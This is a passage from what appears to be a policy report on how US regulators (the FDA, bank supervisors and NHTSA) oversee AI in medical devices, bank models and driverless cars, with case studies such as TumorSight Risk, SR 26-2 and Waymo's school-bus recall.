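In October 2026 the American company SimBioSys (2026) announced a 510(k) clearance for TumorSight Risk. The software uses a breast MRI scan, pathology results and clinical data to score the risk that a patient's cancer will return from 0 to 100.

TumorSight Risk is intended only to predict survival without recurrence at five and ten years in adult women with one common subtype of breast cancer at stages I to IIIA. Doctors should consider its score alongside other factors. The exclusion for programs that advise doctors doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so TumorSight Risk counts as a medical device even if a doctor carefully checks its answer.

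Next, the company had to show that its product was "substantially equivalent" to an older device already on sale. The product can meet that standard and still be, as the company claims, the world's first AI tool to judge this risk from an MRI scan, because the law doesn't require the two devices to be identical. Clearance doesn't mean that the FDA found the tool better than what doctors had before.

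SimBioSys supported its application with the records of 2,129 past patients from four American institutions. The researchers fixed the design in advance and worked blind. Women whom the software rated high-risk were 3.3 times as likely to have a recurrence as those it rated low-risk. The estimated ten-year risk of recurrence was 6.2% for the lowest scores and 34.2% for the highest. The company's figures are fairly good evidence that the score sorts patients correctly, but they don't show that women live longer when their doctors use it.

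### Changing a model after clearance

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, which suits a hip implant. If the device later changes significantly, the maker must generally apply again. Software that improves with new data could therefore need a new application each time it is retrained.

In 2019 the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test each one, and the FDA reviews the plan with the original application. The agency published its final recommendations on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

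Suppose a company wants to retrain a scan reader on images from a new type of MRI machine. Its plan might name the test images, the accuracy the new version must reach and the notice hospitals will receive. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. Offering the tool for a different cancer would change its intended use, so the company should expect to apply again.

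This seems a good answer to the complaint that sector law is too slow for AI, at least for a company that controls its own model. Its weakness is that the company tests its own updates.

### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Laurent (2026) gives the same total in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* and notes the FDA's warning that the list is incomplete. As of July 2025, the most recent date with a firm figure, 1,195 of 1,247 devices (96%) had come through the 510(k) route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

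None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI or a large language model. A spokesperson for the health department, which includes the FDA, confirmed to MedTech Dive that the agency had not authorised a generative device. The FDA has therefore authorised only narrow AI tools, more than three-quarters of them for radiology.

Few of these tools have had a trial that measured whether patients did better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for all 1,357 devices cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Three is very low, even though the search will miss trials that don't name the device and a program that only measures an artery faster may not need a mortality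 trial.

Makers do test accuracy more often. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices. Such a study can show that a tool reads scans well without showing that the reading changes what happens to the patient.

### Recalls

In a recall, a maker corrects or removes a faulty product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. The makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors.

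Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues say is about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. A few devices had many recalls, and only about 3.4% of AI devices had one in their first year. The early timing still suggests that some products already had faults when the FDA cleared them.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, and accounted for 53% of the devices but 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The difference may also arise because big companies probably sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. The analysis did not adjust for sales.

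Ren and colleagues' findings give reason for caution about the link between validation and recalls. They followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that makers had recalled 43 (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. But it was also 12.1% for software combined with hardware, against 2.1% for software alone, so part of the problem may lie in the hardware. After adjusting for other factors, they estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher hazard of recall, but the range of uncertainty included no difference.

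Low recall rates aren't strong evidence that the devices work, either. Hospital staff notice when a scanner stops working, but if a program starts missing slightly more tumours because the hospital's patients or machines have changed, they will find out only if someone is measuring its accuracy.

### What the January 2026 guidance took out of review

On 6 January 2026 the FDA reissued two guidance documents, one on clinical decision support (software that advises health professionals) and one on general wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), lawyers who write for the FDA Law Blog, describe the changes in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* and point out that the agency did not ask for public comment first.

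Under the Cures Act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests or continuous streams of measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about care, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It explains the basis of its advice well enough that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

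The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a particular disease. The agency now intends not to regulate software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also will not regulate some software that gives risk scores, such as a score that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

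The limits of the new policy are unclear. The same heart score needs review if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or if it uses genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger can't tell how far ahead, between 24 hours and several years, a score must predict to avoid review. The FDA also now accepts a more general explanation of how the software reached its advice, which protects trade secrets but gives the doctor less to check.

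Much of this is enforcement discretion. The risk scores may still be devices, but the FDA chooses not to regulate them and can reverse that choice without a new law from Congress.

The wellness guidance reversed a position the FDA had taken against WHOOP, a maker of fitness wristbands. The agency had warned the company that estimating blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease, so the feature was a medical device whatever the company claimed. Under the new guidance, a non-invasive product that estimates blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose can count as a wellness product. Its maker must intend it solely for wellness, make no claims about disease and avoid prompting medical action, among other conditions. The product may suggest seeing a doctor, but it may not tell the user that a reading is abnormal.

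Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that on the same day the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices. Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software but question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry most about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. Makers of exempt products don't need to apply, so the FDA's list can't show how many such scores are in use.

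### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis predictor is the best-known example of what can go wrong without FDA review. Hospitals used it widely even though the FDA had not assessed it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation, a test by independent researchers on their own hospital's patients, and found the missed cases and false alarms described earlier.

The next year the FDA's guidance would have classed such a tool as a device, because it gave a risk score for a specific disease. The 2026 guidance removed that general statement, but a sepsis warning probably still needs review, because sepsis can kill within hours and the FDA still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. A hurried doctor has little chance to check the software's reasoning. Makers do get permission in this area, as in 2025, when the FDA authorised TriVerity, a blood test that uses AI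 to help emergency departments assess patients with suspected sepsis.

Review would have improved the odds of catching Epic's problem, perhaps considerably, because a reviewer who read the list of inputs might have questioned the use of antibiotic prescriptions. But a 510(k) application can rest on past records that the maker supplies, much like Epic's internal tests. A test at a hospital unconnected with Epic was much more likely than review to reveal the fault, and 510(k) clearance doesn't require one.

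### Devices built on generative models

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. Its discussion paper raises ideas but does not propose rules. Patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). The head of the agency's digital health centre has said that formal guidance will follow (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

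In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review, to tools from Cognita and Aidoc that draft reports on chest X-rays. The company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for another report-drafting tool in November. This status alone does not allow a company to sell its product, and all three tools are still waiting for permission.

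The intended use of a generative tool is hard to define. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a device may accept any question, and that a conversation that begins with general information can turn into telling a patient what to do. The FDA is considering whether adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" makes advice any less of an instruction. It is also considering a risk scale based on how independently the tool acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

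Testing is difficult too, because there are too many possible inputs and outputs to cover. The FDA suggests borrowing from how the medical profession assesses doctors, with examinations, supervision and public reporting. It may also accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would be a large change, because the current system's main strength is that it requires permission in advance.

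A pilot called TEMPO already moves in that direction. Participating companies can ask the FDA not to enforce its premarket authorisation requirement while they collect data on how their products perform in use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

The discussion paper is also relevant to the dispute over whether to regulate uses or models. A company that builds a device on someone else's language model may not know how the model works, and would struggle to write a change plan for updates that the developer controls. The FDA suggests letting the model's developer submit a confidential file directly to the agency. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to the drug industry, where a gel capsule manufacturer can show the FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company.

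Submission would be voluntary. If a model's developer declined, the FDA could still refuse the device, but it could not examine the model itself. The FDA needs information from the developer to do its ordinary job as a sector regulator. The suggestion therefore supports Diallo's view that general rules and use rules belong together, and it weighs against the view that use rules are enough.

### Workload and expertise

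The FDA authorised 253 AI devices in 2024, about one every working day, and its list of them grew by 367 between July 2025 and September 2026. The 510(k) route makes this pace possible because comparing a product with a predicate is much less work than establishing from scratch whether it helps patients.

The FDA has more relevant experience than most regulators. It authorised its first AI device in 1995, and its digital health advisers have held two meetings on generative AI. But it has been slow on some basic matters. In mid-2025 it was still developing ways to identify which listed devices used language models, and encouraged companies to disclose such use in their public summaries. The final version of its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives is on the lower-priority "B-list" of an agency agenda.

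Congress and its auditors also have doubts about the agency's powers. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices. Congress has since required a report on whether the agency has enough authority to monitor these devices after hospitals start using them.

To handle the workload, the FDA's commissioner has introduced internal AI tools meant to speed up review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA's list of authorized AI-powered medical devices quietly grows*. Faster review would help with the queue of applications, but judging by the recall record, the weaker stage seems to come after clearance. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still unresolved when their count ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years.

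Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report how generative devices change. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working and that this is "not always happening". Her own medical centre and others like it do a lot of checking themselves, but a small rural hospital that buys the same tool probably has nobody to do it.

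## Finance: continuing supervision of the firms that use models

Bank regulators do most of their work after a model is in use, whereas the FDA examines a device before it goes on sale and then relies heavily on the maker to report problems. An American bank generally needs no permission to start using a new model to decide loans. But examiners inspect the bank regularly for as long as it stays in business, and they can ask about any model it uses.

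Three federal agencies share this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises some state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), state agencies also supervise about 79% of American banks. An examiner who finds a weakness can formally criticise the bank and press it to fix the problem. The agencies can take stronger action if a practice is illegal or "unsafe or unsound".

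Ball and Ramakrishnan had this system in mind when they proposed regulating AI developers as companies. That makes finance an awkward example for the use-based view. A sector regulator does deal with AI in its own field, but by supervising the whole firm.

### What examiners asked for after 2011

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money because a model is wrong or misused. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The 2008 financial crisis was the main reason for it. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how many investments would lose value together in a bad market, and too few people inside the banks were in a position to object, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* recounts.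 By then banks were using models to grant credit, value investments, measure risk and decide how much capital to hold, according to the OCC (2011).

Suppose a bank in 2015 builds a model to predict which borrowers will default. SR 11-7 asked for roughly the following:

1. The bank lists the model in an inventory of all its models.
2. People who did not build the model validate it. They check its assumptions and data, and compare its predictions with what borrowers actually did.
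3. The bank monitors the model in use and reviews it at least once a year. If the model predicted that 4% of borrowers would default and 7% did, the bank adjusts or replaces it.
4. The board of directors, or people it has delegated, approve the bank's policy on models every year.

The principle behind these steps was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve described in 2011 as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get the model changed. Effective challenge depended on these people's incentives, competence and influence. The guidance went into detail on incentives, suggesting, for example, that firms tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A validator whose bonus depends on the volume of new loans has a reason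 to approve a lending model.

There is little public evidence on how well this worked. Examiners' findings are confidential, so nobody outside the agencies can count faulty bank models the way Lee and colleagues counted device recalls. Osterrieder's *Model Risk Governance* cites one well-known failure, the "London Whale" affair, in which traders changed a risk model so that it produced lower risk estimates. Their bank, JPMorgan, lost about $6 billion in 2012. SR 11-7, issued a year earlier, was meant to prevent this kind of mistake but did not. One case doesn't show how many bad models validators stopped, though, and those models rarely make the news.

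### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. Sullivan & Cromwell and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compare the two versions in detail. The main differences are these:

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Most quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules don't count |
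| Size of bank | No minimum, though the FDIC later focused on banks above $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Validators | Detailed advice on their independence and pay | Enough independence to be objective |
| Directors | Approve policy every year | Clear roles and accountability |
| Vendors' models | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and a contingency plan | An understanding of the model and monitoring of its results |

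Orrick attributes the change partly to complaints that examiners and banks had applied SR 11-7 more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at small banks. Banks below the $30 billion threshold must still manage their risks, and the agencies think the guidance may be relevant to those that use many complex models.

The agencies now ask each bank to focus its oversight on the models whose errors would do the most damage. Suppose one model prices a $10 billion mortgage portfolio and another forecasts queues at branches. The bank should validate the mortgage model thoroughly, but it may only need to keep a record of the queue model and check it occasionally. This seems better than spending the same effort on both.

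The change in the guidance's authority is harder to defend. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 wasn't formally binding either, but it referred to "supervisory expectations". American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, considered SR 11-7 a rule in substance. The agencies can still act if poor model management breaks the law or is an unsafe or unsound practice. But an examiner who could once object that a bank had skipped its annual review now probably has to show that skipping it was dangerous, which is much harder before the model has lost money.

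American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the new approach, arguing that SR 11-7 dealt with the risk of using bad models, while its replacement also covers the risk of not using models. A bank that delays a better fraud detector for a year while it completes the paperwork will lose money to fraud in the meantime.

### The exclusion of generative AI and agents

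The new guidance covers ordinary statistical models and older kinds of AI. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". According to a footnote, a bank should use its general risk management to decide how to control any tool outside the guidance.

An American Banker article accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for large language models and was slowing down careful projects, but criticizes the agencies for removing it without a replacement. SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents work on one process, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an error can spread and nobody may be clearly responsible for it. Insurance may not cover the loss, because since January 2026 standard policy wording has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

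Other commentators think critics have misread the exclusion. The article on regulatory silence argues that the agencies left these tools out because no fixed framework could keep up with them, and that existing duties continue to apply. Sullivan & Cromwell likewise conclude that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI as they manage any others. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

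The critics may also overestimate what banks lost. The 2011 definition of a model covered only methods with a quantitative output. A language model that read a loan application and estimated the chance of default would have met it, but one that drafted letters to customers probably would not. Banks applied SR 11-7 only by analogy to much of what they now do with generative AI.

Still, the general duty doesn't specify how often a bank should test a customer-service agent, who should test it or how many wrong answers are too many. The defenders are right about the law, but the critics are right that banks and examiners no longer share a standard for judging whether a bank has done enough. This matters most at smaller banks, which have fewer people who can work out their own standard.

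### What examiners ask now

By June, without waiting for new guidance, examiners were asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. They also asked about vendors, client data and "kill switches" that turn a system off. By October they were asking whether banks used Chinese-made models, what limits they placed on agents and whether they could trace an agent's decisions, as Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports. The agencies were gathering information and had not restricted particular uses.

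In September the association of state bank supervisors published questions, document lists and risk tiers for its members' examiners. On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners on "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to pay most attention to what could happen if a system fails or somebody misuses it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

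The framework has sixteen components, including data, privacy, cybersecurity and testing, and four illustrative tiers of risk. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for placing a use in a tier:

- the consequences of the decision
- whether anyone can reverse it
- the effect on customers or the bank's finances
- how independently the system acts
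- how sensitive the data is
- whether anyone can explain the output
- where the system came from

An agent that answers questions about branch opening hours would rank low on most of these factors. If the bank let it waive fees and change customers' addresses, its tier could rise even though the underlying model was the same. This is a clear example of use-based regulation, and it avoids the problem Narayanan and Kapoor saw in labelling all of insurance or hiring "high-risk".

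The OCC also warns examiners about nominal human supervision. An employee who approves 400 transactions an hour has nine seconds to review each one. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* explains that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and time to reject or stop what the system does. Testing must also change, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions and its supplier may update it frequently. A single validation before launch therefore proves much less than it would for a credit-scoring model.

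The November framework answers part of the critics' complaint, but it advises examiners and places no duty on banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it sets no enforceable standards or new expectations. The framework also applies only to banks that the OCC supervises.

In April the agencies also promised to issue a joint request for information "in the near future". According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the request will cover model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative AI and agents. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still called it "planned" in July, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by late November. They last asked the industry about AI in 2021. The CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment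 on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* shows that they asked how firms governed and controlled AI, what obstacles firms met and whether firms needed the law clarified.

The FDIC has published its own, narrower request about how it examines banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the agency asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of a new tool from a well-controlled experiment, and how they should assess a bank's response to AI threats.

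Supervision depends on examiners objecting to a practice before it causes a loss. In October Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies to withdraw recent policies that make it harder to criticise a bank formally, as Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports. Those policies could weaken supervision more than the exclusion of generative AI does.

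### Models the bank did not build

A bank remains responsible for a model it buys. Under SR 11-7 it was supposed to get evidence from the vendor about how the model was developed, validate it independently and have a plan in case the vendor failed. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data or methods as trade secrets. It asks the bank to understand a vendor's model as well as it can and keep checking the model's results.

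A bank that buys a credit score with secret workings can still check it well by waiting two years and counting how many of the borrowers it rated low-risk defaulted. This method works badly for a chatbot that answers questions about mortgages, because there is no equivalent of a default to count. The bank has to read a sample of the answers and judge them.

Software products now often contain models that the seller did not build. A bank may buy a debt-collection tool from a software firm that built it on another company's language model. The bank has no contract with the model's developer and may not know which model the tool uses. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) concludes that the bank still answers to the regulator if the tool leaks data or harms customers. The OCC suggests that banks consider whether their contracts require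 notice of important changes to a model and let them test it or stop using it. A large bank may get these terms, but a small one probably can't, which is one example of the wider difficulty firms have in checking models they did not build.

The agencies are relaxing their guidance on vendors at the same time. In September they proposed replacing the 2023 version, which they think banks applied too uniformly and which discouraged deals with newer firms. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that departing from the new guidance would not itself lead to supervisory action. The agencies have since extended the comment period, which was due to end on 16 November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

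### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders also have a duty to each applicant that doesn't depend on an examiner's judgement. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The duty covers lenders in general, including non-banks.

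This limits how opaque a lending model can be. Suppose a lender requires a score of 640 and an applicant gets 600. The lender can change one fact at a time to match a typical successful applicant and recalculate the score. Lower card balances might add 30 points, no recent missed payments 25 and a longer credit history 5. The lender would then give the card balances and missed payments as its main reasons for rejecting the application.

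A simple scoring formula gives exact reasons for a credit decision. In a complex model the facts interact, so the effect of card balances may depend on the applicant's income, and different explanation methods can give different reasons. A large language model is even harder to explain, and it can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with what produced the decision. A lender that can't identify the real reasons can't comply with the law, even if the model is accurate.

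The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 position, which Diallo described, applied the old duty to give reasons for refusing credit to new models, but the duty itself comes from statute and regulation. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models in April 2026, but that did not change lenders' obligations. Steptoe's November analysis confirms that fair-lending and consumer-disclosure law applies in the same way when lenders use AI. The duty to give reasons is probably the best example in finance of a use-based rule that still works when the technology changes, because it applies to the refusal and legislators didn't have to anticipate the kind of model behind it.

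### Circuit breakers

Financial markets had to deal with fast automation before generative AI existed. Staff of the two federal market regulators traced much of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 to one investment firm's sale of 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, linked to the S&P 500 share index. The firm's program matched its selling pace to trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures exchange's safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover.

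Regulators and exchanges afterwards introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares, and later replaced these with price bands. Nobody may trade a share outside its band, and trading pauses for five minutes if the price gets stuck at the edge. They also tightened the older market-wide limits. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 can stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. These limits stopped trading four times in March 2020, during the panic over the pandemic.

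A circuit breaker responds to the price, so a regulator doesn't need to inspect anyone's program or know whether a person or a machine is selling. That makes it cheap to run and hard to avoid, but it depends on conditions that are unusual outside markets. The exchange sees every trade, everyone agrees on what the price is, and a short pause does little harm.

The OCC now points to circuit breakers and rate limits as possible controls for banks' AI agents. A bank could, for example, suspend an agent that handles refunds once it has paid out $50,000 in an hour. Choosing what to measure is difficult. National Law Review notes that a system can take harmful actions while working normally in a technical sense. An agent that gives 5,000 customers the wrong interest rate would not trip a limit on payments. Agents that move money between several firms are even harder to monitor, since no single bank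 sees everything they do.

### Britain

British regulators also supervise the firm. The Bank of England, through its Prudential Regulation Authority, oversees the safety of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers. The Bank's principles on model risk took effect in 2024, mainly for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. As published, they had no exclusion for generative AI like the American one. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones.

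Britain also makes senior bankers personally accountable for the parts of the business they run. American Banker ends its criticism of the April guidance by asking whether a bank could name the person responsible for each of its agents. The British regime identifies an executive who must answer for the department using an agent, but not a person responsible for each one.

By October 2026 the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack or failure, according to Khaleej Times. They feared that advances in AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than expected. CNA describes a similar concern in the United States that Anthropic's Mythos model could help attackers find flaws in banks' old computer systems. Bank supervisors can make a bank repair its systems and rehearse its recovery, but their powers don't extend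 to the developer of a model that criminals use against the bank.

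## Road transport: crash reports, investigations and recalls

American road-safety regulators do most of their work after something has gone wrong. A car maker can sell a new model without federal approval because the company itself certifies that the car meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then collects crash reports, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. States decide who may drive on their roads, and some require companies to get a permit before running driverless cars.

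### Standards without a driving test

The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how well software drives. If software drives dangerously, NHTSA relies on its power over defects, which applies to unreasonable safety risks even if no standard covers them. Companies usually recall a faulty product themselves, but NHTSA can order a recall if they refuse.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began a commercial taxi service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that they met every applicable federal safety standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine how far the certification relied on Tesla's judgment that some standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The cars could keep running during the audit.

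NHTSA is working on eight sets of changes to the standards, on subjects such as brake pedals, windscreen wipers and mirrors (Abraham, 2026, *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin*). The government is also working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, which would be closer to a driving test (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*).

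### What companies must report

Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive without a person watching the road, or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The requirement applies if the system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, according to an NHTSA statement copied on OMB.report.

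NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025 but kept its basic structure, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because the car needed towing. They must still report it if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* argues that the government should have strengthened the programme. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for three more years. The association of state motor-vehicle agencies, AAMVA, supported the request and described the order as NHTSA's main source of prompt, compulsory data on these systems.

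The reports don't include crash rates because the order does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven. NHTSA also warns that companies sometimes put a system in the wrong category, so raw totals can mislead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), crashes involving Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tripled in Los Angeles in 2025 as it put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per million miles has been falling.

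### From a news report to a recall

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus while children were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA learned of it from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars had passed 100 million driverless miles in July and were adding about 2 million a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

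The crash-reporting order had not alerted NHTSA because there was no crash. It did alert the agency in January 2026, when a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The company's crash report prompted an investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

Waymo explained the school-bus fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were designed to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After a 20 August software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, a car waiting beside a stopped bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Waymo did not need a regulator's permission for that release. A medical-device maker that changed its product this much would probably have needed a new application or a change plan that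 the FDA had already reviewed.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. No car went back to a workshop, because Waymo owned and had already updated them all. The recall was still useful because it put the defect and the promised remedy on public record, where NHTSA could later check them.

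NHTSA has considerable power to get information. On 3 December it sent Waymo twelve groups of questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus and what relevant changes Waymo might make in the next 120 days. It also requested video of each incident and an explanation of the software's decisions. The penalty for not answering can reach $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. After 36 days, the penalty for one unanswered request could exceed the $1 million maximum for a violation of California's SB 53.

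NHTSA was less forceful about the cars themselves. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were travelling. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo said its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

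### After the fix

On 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order them.

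The recall corrected how the software weighed blocking a bus against waiting for it, but it could not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported violations had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

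NHTSA investigated the original incident in less than a month but took almost a year to open an inquiry into the fix. It seems better at finding faults than at confirming that they have been fixed.

### California stops Cruise, then Waymo's freeway service

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

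Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for crash reports that had left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Crash reporting depends on companies telling the truth, and when Cruise did not, the state had the quickest remedy.

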